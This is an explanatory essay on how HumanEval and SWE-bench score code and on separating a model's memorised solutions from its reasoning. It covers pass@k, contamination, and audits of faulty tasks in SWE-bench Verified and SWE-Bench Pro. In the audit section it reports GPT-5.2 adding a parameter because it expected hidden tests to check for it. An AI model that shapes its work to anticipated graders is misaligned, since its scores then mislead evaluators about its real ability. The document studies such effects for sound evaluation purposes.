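# Separating memorisation from reasoning in coding benchmarks

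## How HumanEval and SWE-bench turn code into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic way to mark the answers. Researchers give each problem to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next), run the code it writes, and report the share of problems on which the code works. Two benchmarks became standard, one after the other. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of short Python functions. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from large open-source projects.

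A model can pass a problem in HumanEval or SWE-bench by reasoning about the code, by applying a stock idiom that happens to fit, or by reproducing a solution from its training text. All three count equally towards the percentage, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model can reason about code. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know how the percentage is calculated.

### Unit tests and HumanEval

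Both benchmarks score code with unit tests. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the result. For example, if the task is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, a unit test might call the function on the list 1, 2, 3 and check that it returns 2, 3, 4. If the function returns anything else or crashes, the test fails.

Earlier evaluations typically compared the model's text with a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued that this cannot work well for code because many different programs do the same job. They tried BLEU, a common measure of text similarity, on their own model's answers and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Running the code against tests avoids this problem, but the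 score is then only as good as the tests.

HumanEval has 164 problems. Each consists of a function's name and inputs, a short English description, a reference solution and some tests, 7.7 on average. The model gets the name, inputs and description, and has to write the body of the function. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list of whole numbers. Python counts positions from zero, so in the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the even positions hold 5 and 7. Both are odd, so the answer is 12. In the list 30, 13, 24, 321 the even positions hold 30 and 24. Neither is odd, so the answer is 0.

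A correct solution fits on one line, but Codex, the OpenAI model introduced in the paper, found one in only about 17% of its attempts. It wrote the add-one function correctly about 90% of the time. On a harder problem, undoing a scheme that shuffles the letters of a string in groups of three, it succeeded about once in 200 attempts.

### Pass@k

A model's answer to the same problem varies from one attempt to the next because the software that runs the model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random. A single attempt per problem therefore gives a noisy score. The usual remedy is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests.

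The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts and see whether any of them passes, but that estimate is itself noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of attempts, n (they used 200), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then averaged over all the problems. The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$, also written C(n,k), stands for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible set of k attempts, and the top counts the sets made up entirely of failures. So the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed, and one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one of them passed.

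Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. Seven of the 10 attempts fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the plain success rate. For k = 5, C(7,5) = 21 of the C(10,5) = 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 directly from the 30% success rate, as 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, gives a biased estimate.

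The reported score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure assumes that someone uses the tests to pick out a working attempt. A programmer asking a model for a function does not normally have those tests, so pass@1 is closer to what a user gets.

### Building SWE-bench from real bug fixes

Unlike most programming work, HumanEval problems are self-contained. SWE-bench takes its problems from GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the history of every change. A user who finds a bug opens an "issue" describing it. A developer then proposes a fix as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it.

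Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, since a developer who fixes a bug often adds a test for it. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the candidates that installed and ran properly and had at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

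For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests. The model has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to delete and add. The benchmark also includes the gold patch, the human-written change that fixed the issue in the real project. Evaluators withhold this patch as the reference solution. Gold patches touch an average of 32.8 lines in 1.7 files.

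Two groups of hidden tests, which the model does not see, decide whether a patch resolves a task. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the gold patch and passed after it, and they check whether the issue is fixed. The regression tests passed both before and after the gold patch, and they check that the new code has not broken something else. The median task has around 51 regression tests. A patch must pass every test in both groups to resolve the task, but in principle it does not have to resemble the gold patch. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

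### One task from issue to verdict

Jimenez and colleagues trace one task through the whole process. It comes from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation pages from comments in code. A Sphinx add-on that formats lists of a function's parameters did not properly format sections headed "Other Parameters" when a particular setting was on. The person who reported the issue gave examples that reproduced it and pointed to the code they suspected.

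The model was SWE-Llama, which Jimenez and colleagues had trained on 19,000 issues and fixes from other Python projects and released openly. It received the issue text, some instructions, an example of the patch format, and the full contents of the files that the gold patch changes, about 1,560 lines in all. The gold patch makes one function check the setting and, if it is on, treat "Other Parameters" the way the program already treats ordinary parameters. SWE-Llama's patch edited the same function but left out the check, so the function behaved as though the setting were always on.

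The evaluators applied the patch and ran the tests. The patch failed a test that builds documentation with the setting off and compares the output with the expected text. SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so the patch was marked "not resolved" even though it changed the right function in the right file.

### Choosing the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

Most scores that labs have published since 2024 are for a subset called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made it because some of the original tasks were close to impossible, with issues that were too vague or tests that rejected valid fixes. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks picked at random from the full set. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the tests were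 to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three rated it 2 or higher on either question, or if it had other major problems.

That rule removed a task if even one reviewer flagged a problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks and left roughly 540. To choose the final 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that reviewers expected to take a developer more than an hour, then picked the rest at random. Even so, reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take more than an hour, while 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

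GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, resolved 16% of tasks in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% in Verified. Easier tasks could explain part of the increase, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. This would be expected if the reviewers had mainly removed tasks that no fix could pass.

The review did not fix the narrow range of projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the 2,294 original tasks (37%) and 231 of the 500 in Verified (46%), according to the counts in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). Flask, another web framework, supplies one Verified task. Django tasks therefore account for nearly half of a Verified score. Django is old, popular and public, so any training set of open-source code probably contains a lot of it.

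### Coding agents and harnesses

In the Sphinx example, the model answered in one go, using files selected for it. Models in 2023 could not take in a whole repository, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to choose which files to show. In almost half the tasks, at one of the input limits they tried, the search found none of the files that needed changing. Claude 2, the best model in the paper, resolved 1.96% of the tasks with the files the search chose and 4.8% when given the right ones.

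Evaluators now mostly run models as coding agents, meaning the model works in a loop with tools, editing files and running code before it submits an answer. It can search the repository, reproduce the bug and try out a fix. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its prompt, tools and limits during an evaluation.

The harness can change a model's score considerably. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% on Verified with a custom harness. They measured 33% for one version of DeepSeek R1 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. To compare models fairly, the SWE-bench team runs each one in the same minimal agent, which has only a command line. The top model in the team's February 2026 run, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8%.

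The number of tasks scored also varies slightly, because some tests need network access or outdated software and do not run reliably everywhere. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. A model that resolves 75% of 477 tasks would score under 72% if the missing 23 counted as failures, so gaps of two or three points between scores from different labs may mean very little.

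### Training data, cutoffs and contamination

A model's training data is the text and code it learned from. For Codex, this included Python files that OpenAI collected in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories. The training cutoff is the date after which no data entered the model's training. Contamination occurs when the training data contains benchmark problems or solutions.

Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 HumanEval problems by hand to limit contamination, because GitHub already held solutions to many existing programming exercises, including more than ten repositories of answers to problems from Codeforces, a competition site. They conceded that this did not guarantee that every problem was new. They published the problems and reference solutions on GitHub in 2021, so a model with a later training cutoff may have trained on them.

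SWE-bench never had that protection, because its gold patches were in public repositories before the benchmark existed. Brand and Denain found that half of the issues in the Verified subset date from 2020 or earlier. When OpenAI released the subset, it warned that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated.

### Where the two benchmarks stand at the end of 2026

HumanEval no longer separates the best models. By mid-2025 OpenAI's *simple-evals* page listed o4-mini at 99.3% on its highest reasoning setting. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding tools, puts frontier models at 95% or above and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the problems. Researchers call this saturation, which the EvalEval Coalition (2026) defines as the top models being statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. Small differences between scores near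 the maximum are hard to interpret. In OpenAI's table, o3 on its highest setting scored 88.4%, although it beat o4-mini on a test of graduate-level science.

On 23 February 2026, when the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were about 81%, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark, which it had helped to make. It cited faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks that also come from the history of real repositories. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit found many faulty tasks in Pro too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the withdrawal to July 2026.

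Some other labs kept using Verified after OpenAI dropped it. A June 2026 table in R&D World (2026), which draws on the labs' own documents, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, but gives no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A score of 95% leaves only 25 tasks unsolved. Some developers have moved to newer benchmarks that leave more room for improvement. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which launched a coding model on 24 November, includes a table of results on five benchmarks, but not HumanEval or SWE-bench Verified. The best score in the table on one of them, FrontierCode 2.0, is 47.3%.

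## Why a passing solution may not show reasoning

It is tempting to read a score of 95% on SWE-bench Verified as a measure of how well a model reasons about code. The argument against that reading has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Unit tests check what code does on chosen inputs. They don't check how the model arrived at the code.
2. Recall, a familiar idiom and reasoning from the problem statement can all lead to code that passes the same tests.
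3. So a pass, taken alone, does not show which of these the model used.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, make this argument about reasoning benchmarks in general. They grade the evidence for claims about reasoning, with results that report only final answers, including pass@k, at Level 0. Such results show that a system can do the task but not how. At Level 1 the evaluator also publishes the model's intermediate steps, and at Level 2 someone has checked that the steps are correct. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise says that pass@k does not separate memorised patterns from algorithmic reasoning.

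The words "taken alone" matter, because an evaluator often knows something else about the problem, such as when it was written. Bayes' rule shows how much a pass adds to that:

$$\frac{P(\text{derived}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{recalled}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{derived})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{recalled})}\times\frac{P(\text{derived})}{P(\text{recalled})}$$

Suppose an evaluator initially considers a model equally likely to derive a solution or recall one. If derived solutions pass 90% of the time and recalled ones 99%, a pass only moves the odds of derivation to recall from 1:1 to 10:11. If the evaluator then changes the problem so that recalled solutions pass only 5% of the time and derived ones still pass 90%, a pass moves the odds to 18:1. Most methods for separating recall from reasoning either make recall less likely to work, as in this example, or look for signs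 that the model had a stored solution to recall.

A failed task doesn't necessarily show that a model can't reason, either. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A student can perform well by cheating, or perform badly by panicking despite knowing the subject. Similarly, a model can fail a task it could have reasoned through, for instance because the tests reject valid fixes, as some in the original SWE-bench did.

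These doubts are about how much a particular benchmark score shows about reasoning, not about whether models can reason at all. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered. One of the problems it speeds up, 3SUM, asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had improved on that only marginally. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps, which refutes a standard assumption that no such improvement was possible. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and the model found the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) with no human input. Claude also proved the main results in Lean,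 a proof-checking language. Nobody had published this algorithm, so the model can't have copied it from its training data.

### What a model may have stored

Three kinds of stored knowledge can help a model pass a coding benchmark, and they differ in how useful they are elsewhere.

The narrowest thing a model can memorise is the solution itself, such as a HumanEval reference solution or a SWE-bench gold patch. A memorised solution helps with little beyond that problem and close copies of it.

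A model may also know the particular repository, including which file handles which feature, what the maintainers call things and how they usually fix bugs. This knowledge helps with the many Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified and with other work on Django, but not with a company's private code. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tests for it by asking models to name the faulty file from the issue text alone. Repository knowledge is hard to isolate even when the task is only to answer questions about code. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks of that type left each project's documentation in place, so a correct answer could come from the code, the documentation or memory.

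The broadest kind of memorisation is knowledge of a language's libraries and idioms. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters in a string. OpenAI's reference solution is a single call to Python's built-in `swapcase` method. Another problem is to return the length of a string, and the reference solution is a call to `len`. A model that has learned these calls can solve both problems without working out an algorithm, but the same knowledge is useful in almost any Python program.

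### One problem, solved by recall, idiom and derivation

The first problem in HumanEval asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold and reports whether any two numbers are closer to each other than the threshold. For the list 1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 and a threshold of 0.3, the answer is yes, because 2.8 and 3.0 differ by 0.2. The reference solution uses two nested loops to compare each number with every other number and returns "true" as soon as it finds a pair that is close enough.

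A model that has memorised the reference solution can reproduce it. A model that knows a common idiom for finding close values can sort the list and compare only neighbours. An example in *SolidCoder* (2026), which describes a system for generating code, uses this second method.

A model could also derive either version from the problem statement. "Any two numbers" means every pair, and "closer than the threshold" means that the absolute difference is smaller than the threshold, which gives the two loops. For the sorted version, if a ≤ b ≤ c, the gap from a to c is at least as large as the gap from a to b, so it is enough to check neighbours.

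The finished code often doesn't show which of these happened. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) prints answers to this problem from Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta. They use two loops, but the inner loop starts one place after the outer one, so the code checks each pair once. The reference solution may check each pair twice. The model could have reworded a reference solution it remembered, used the standard way to compare pairs, or derived the code. In the *SolidCoder* example, the model first wrote a plan and checked it against the sample inputs, but a model can recall a plan too.

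Passing the tests doesn't show reasoning either. The two loops and the sorted version both pass all seven, even though the sorted version in *SolidCoder* reorders the caller's list as a side effect. Code that wrongly counted two numbers exactly one threshold apart as "closer" would also pass. Only one test includes such pairs, and its list also contains 2.2 and 3.1, whose difference of 0.9 is below the threshold of 1.0, so the answer is yes either way.

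Changing the problem can separate the three. If an evaluator keeps the task but renames the function and describes the numbers as temperature readings, a model that depends on the familiar text may fail, while the idiom and the derivation still work. The evaluator could also make the numbers times on a 12-hour clock, so that 11.9 and 0.1 are only 0.2 apart. For the list 0.1, 4.0, 8.0, 11.9 and a threshold of 0.3, the correct answer is then yes, but the reference solution and the sorting idiom both return no because the smallest ordinary difference is 3.9. To solve this version, a model has to notice that distance works differently and change the code to match.

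| Version of the problem | Reproducing the stored solution | Sorting and comparing neighbours | Deriving from the stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| New names and wording, same task | May fail | Passes | Passes |
| Times on a 12-hour clock | Fails | Fails | Passes, barring slips |

Changing the problem to ask for the closest pair, rather than whether a close pair exists, would be a poor choice, because that is already another HumanEval problem and its reference solution has nearly the same loops. Even the clock version could be solved from memory, since a model could combine the stored loops with the standard formula for distances that wrap around. Passing the clock version shows that a model can handle the change, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know, but the model may still have recalled its answer to the original problem.

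### Defining memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues sort correct answers into three groups. *Memorisation* is reproducing a sequence of tokens from training almost exactly, and it usually fails if the wording changes more than slightly. Their example is a multiple-choice question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never met the term can't work it out. *Comprehension* is answering from learned associations that survive rewording. If a question says Sammy wants to go where the people are and asks where he might go, a model can pick "populated areas" because it has learned to associate the two phrases.

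*Reasoning*, in their account, is a search for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer, by way of intermediate concepts. Formally, it is a series of states

$$s_1=f_1(x),\quad s_2=f_2(s_1),\quad \ldots,\quad s_k=f_k(s_{k-1})$$

where x is the input, each f is a step, and the process stops at the first state that meets a stopping condition. Both the choice of the next step and the point at which to stop must depend on what has happened so far.

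One HumanEval problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which Euclid's method can find. Each step replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and the method stops when the second number is 0. Starting from 144 and 60, the pairs are (60, 24), (24, 12) and (12, 0), so the method reaches the answer, 12, in three steps, while 49 and 14 take only two.

This example shows why the definition is hard to apply to code. The method fits in four lines of Python that appear in many tutorials. A model that writes them from memory has done no searching, because the computer does that when it runs the program. Asking a model to write the program therefore tests something different from asking it to follow the program by hand.

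The definition of memorisation is too narrow for code, because programs can do the same thing in very different words. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for stored logic that a comparison of texts would miss. They took pairs of closely related models, one trained on a particular body of code and one stopped before that training, and gave both the opening of a function from that code. A coding agent then ran the original function and each model's version on about ten varied inputs. A function counted as "functionally memorised" if it met three conditions:

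- The trained model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its text was not close to the original's.
- The other model's version did not behave like the original.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three, depending on the model and the code. The researchers picked functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules, so the figures don't apply to code in general. But a definition that requires near-exact text would miss all of these cases.

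A match with the training data does not by itself prove that a model memorised a particular file, so the comparison model matters too. On one set of Python functions, a model trained on them reproduced 1.6% almost word for word, while a counterpart not trained on them reproduced 1.2%. Some code is predictable enough to write without having seen that copy of it, or exists in similar form elsewhere in the training data.

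The term "comprehension" covers too much, from knowing that `swapcase` exists to rebuilding a complicated algorithm in an unfamiliar language. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can produce code: reciting a stored text, retrieving a known algorithm and writing it out afresh, and synthesising a solution it has not seen in that form. Each tends to fail differently. Recitation breaks when the expected text is missing, retrieval gets worse as the form of the problem differs more from the training data, and synthesis may fail on new problems.

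Researchers tested 15 small and medium-sized models on 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. The average pass rate was 41.2%, and the best model reached 88.0%. Many of the problems involve networks of connected points, which can be given to a program as a list of connections or as a grid with a row and a column for every point. Pass rates dropped by more than 10 percentage points when the input changed from the list to the grid, although the algorithm was the same. This fits the idea that the models had learned these algorithms in particular forms, though the grid version may be harder to program.

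Maveli and colleagues also found that no two models wrote identical solutions, and took this as a sign of retrieval rather than recitation. But each model could have recited a different source, which weakens that evidence. They concede that a model's outward behaviour is not enough to fully distinguish retrieval from synthesis.

For evaluating code, it is more practical to define memorisation as storing specific training text, or a close variant, so that the model can reproduce it later. Reasoning can then mean deriving an answer from the stated problem and rules by a method that still works when familiar wording, names or solutions are removed. Under these definitions, knowledge of libraries and idioms is material that a model can reason with, rather than memorisation of a solution or reasoning itself.

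With this definition of reasoning, an evaluator can test a model without access to its internal process, and a one-step derivation counts as reasoning. But a model with a large enough stock of idioms could solve many altered versions of a problem without deriving much. Nwadike and colleagues would call that comprehension, and they prefer to check the intermediate steps directly. They admit that the steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

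### Objections to the distinction

Knowing libraries is part of being a good programmer, so it makes little sense to treat that knowledge as contamination. *CodeSense* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about what code does, counts the meaning of library calls as part of what a model has to understand. In C, for example, a program reserves memory with `malloc` and releases it with `free`. To find a certain kind of security flaw, a model has to remember that the two calls belong together and then reason about whether they are paired on every path through the program. A benchmark that removed all library knowledge would measure something narrower than programming. Such knowledge is still worth separating from reasoning, because not all of it carries over to a new language or a company's own libraries.

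Employers trust coding tests even though human programmers also rely on memory. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why that trust may not extend to models. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. The paper defines a keystone set as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly in full only if they understand the concept. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, they can answer every question in the set correctly without understanding the concept.

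To see whether this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example of it on request. When judging whether a given example was genuine, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and none of the concepts were about code, so these rates are weak evidence of how well current models program. That doesn't change the logical point that an exam designed for people needs separate evidence that it works for models.

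A harder objection is that most real solutions mix recall with new work, so a pass can show both. Claude's algorithm for 3SUM, for example, modifies a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. That method uses an algebraic identity of Arnold Schönhage's. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Claude had to know the older work and find a use for it that these two experts had missed.

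Research on how models learn also supports the objection. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) mentions evidence that memorisation may be a prerequisite for generalisation, the ability to handle new cases. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats memorisation as the basis of generalisation, and cites work showing that one network can store facts and learn general rules at the same time.

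*E2E-SWE* (2026) looked for copying in large programs. Each of its 186 tasks requires a coding agent to build a whole repository from a written specification, and is based on a public project that may have been in the models' training data. The researchers measured copying as the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also occurred in the original project. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had a task where this share was about 98%, and 24 to 30 tasks where it was over half. Eight of the 13 models had no task above half.

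However, success rates were not consistently higher on tasks with more copying. On the tasks with more than half overlap, Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than on the rest, Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. Opus 5 had only 25 such tasks, so its 9.6 points amount to two or three extra successes. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so these differences don't isolate the effect of copying. The results do show that a model can reproduce much of a project and still fail the tests, which the researchers wrote from scratch. The objection therefore holds against any attempt to label each pass as either recall or reasoning, but an evaluator can still ask how far the score would fall if a particular kind of stored knowledge were unavailable.

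Finally, how a model reached a passing solution can matter even to a user who cares only whether the code works. It doesn't matter for a program that the user has already tested thoroughly, but people mostly consult benchmark scores to decide whether to trust code they haven't tested, or to choose a model before it has written any. In Python and JavaScript, the most common failure that Maveli and colleagues found was code that ran without raising an error but gave the wrong result, which a user without good tests may not notice.

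### Which uses of a score depend on the distinction

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an approach to testing in which validity depends on how a score is interpreted or used, rather than being a property of the test itself. The same SWE-bench result can therefore be good evidence for one decision and poor evidence for another.

The distinction matters little to someone who wants help with routine work on Django, because whatever a model has stored about Django will help there much as it did on the benchmark. It also matters little to a developer who reruns the same benchmark to check that a harness update hasn't broken anything. More generally, Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. That holds only if the two samples are alike in every relevant way, including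 how much of each was in the training data.

The distinction between memorisation and reasoning matters much more when new work differs from the benchmark in a way that makes some stored knowledge useless. On a company's private code, a model has no memory of the repository or its fixes, though its knowledge of Python still helps. In a new programming language, much of its library knowledge no longer applies either. *EsoLang-Bench* tests this case by setting familiar problems in obscure languages. On an unsolved problem, the model may know every library and idiom involved but has no finished answer to recall. A high score on old public tasks could overstate performance in all three cases, by different amounts.

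The other important case is safety decisions, where a company or government may use coding scores to judge whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack or do AI research without help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cautions against basing policy decisions about safety or capability on benchmark results alone. It asks researchers to say what decision a score is meant to inform before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a similar standard to safety studies. One of its criteria for a "reasonable" rating on whether a study measures what it claims to is that the researchers rule out, or at least address, other explanations, including memorisation.

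If recall inflates a benchmark score, people may think a model is more independent than it is and restrict it more than they need to. But if faulty tests or an awkward harness lower the score, they may conclude that a capable model is harmless and leave out a safeguard it needed.

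## Checking whether the tests reward the right thing

Before asking how a model reached its answers, an evaluator should check that the tests accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. A faulty test can favour recall over reasoning. For example, a hidden test might require a function name that the task never mentions. A model that works out a correct fix will probably choose another name and fail, while one that remembers the original fix will use the required name and pass.

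*Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, distinguishes test instances, which evaluators may hide, from requirements, which they should not. If the task is to write a program that reads any valid file in JSON, a common data format, a hidden test can fairly use a file the model has never seen. If the task mentions only JSON and CSV files but the tests also include YAML, a third format, the evaluator has added a requirement without telling the model.

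Faulty tasks affect reasoning and recall differently:

| Fault | A model that derives a correct fix | A model that remembers the original fix |
|---|---|---|
| Test demands an unstated detail | Usually fails | Passes |
| Test checks a feature missing from the description | Usually fails | Passes |
| Test is too weak | Passes, but so do some wrong fixes | Passes |
| Issue text contains the solution | Passes, but so does a model that copies it | Passes |

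### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI decided to drop SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of an audit of the benchmark's hardest tasks. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

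The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too strict and rejected working solutions for lacking a detail not given in the task description. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked extra features that the description left out. The other 7 faulty tasks (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in the code that give a value's type. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` is a string.

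The developer who fixed this wrote a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model puts the same logic in a function with another name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, so the model's version fails even if it draws every diagram correctly.

The task sympy-18199 shows the other common fault, which is that the tests check behaviour the issue doesn't mention. SymPy is a Python library for mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developer's pull request also fixed two other issues and made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three fixes, but the model is given only one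 issue. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

### What a pass on a faulty task can show

OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2, a later model, had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that stops a set of web forms from creating new database records. The task description does not explicitly ask for a parameter with that name.

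In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 suggested that `edit_only` may have arrived in Django 4.1 or 4.2, identified the repository as a development version of 4.1, and chose to add the parameter on the grounds that hidden tests would check for it. Django 4.1 did introduce `edit_only`, so the model got the name from information about a later version of the code it was editing.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how strong this kind of evidence is. Suppose a model working only from the issue and the code would choose the name `edit_only` one time in 20, while a model that remembers Django 4.1 would always choose it. If recall and derivation were equally likely beforehand, a pass would make the odds 20:1 in favour of recall. If the name were more obvious, and half of all developers might choose it, the odds would be only 2:1.

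Knowing about `edit_only` is also different from having memorised the gold patch. Anyone using Django 4.1 may need to know about the parameter, and it gives the answer away here only because the task is set before that version came out. OpenAI has more direct evidence of memorised patches, from prompts that got several models to reproduce them.

The audit also implies a rough limit on honest scores. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in Verified, so if nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, no honest score could exceed 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, Fable 5 failed 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks.

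A score that high shows that the faulty tasks are not all impossible and that the model's code included many details missing from the descriptions, but it does not show that the model remembered those details. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a model can also guess such a detail or infer it from the repository. For example, the tests for pylint-4551 import a function called `get_visibility` from the same file as `get_annotation`, so a model that follows the local naming style has a fair chance of picking the right name. OpenAI's selection rule also let in tasks that o3 solved in some of its 64 runs, so those tasks were clearly possible.

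A score below 83.6% doesn't rule out recall either, because a model could reproduce memorised solutions to many sound tasks and fail all the faulty ones.

### The same problem in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement until its July 2026 audit. The benchmark has 731 public tasks and some private ones. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

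The audit covered the public tasks. An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one, AI agents examined each task several times, with access to the repository and the ability to run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis. They identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

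In one broken task, the model has to turn entries in a table of contents into lines of text. The instructions specify the spacing exactly, and their examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

The best model had already scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the 249 tasks that the engineers marked as broken. Without those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 66%. The model could pass some of them partly because some faults make a task easier. A low-coverage test, for example, checks too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark.

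Without those 69 tasks, 180 broken ones remain and the limit rises to about 75%, still below 80.3%. The best model failed about 144 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 36 of the 180. As with Verified, it could have passed them through recall, inference or luck. For example, an unclear description may have two sensible readings, and a model that picks the one the tests expect will pass without inside knowledge.

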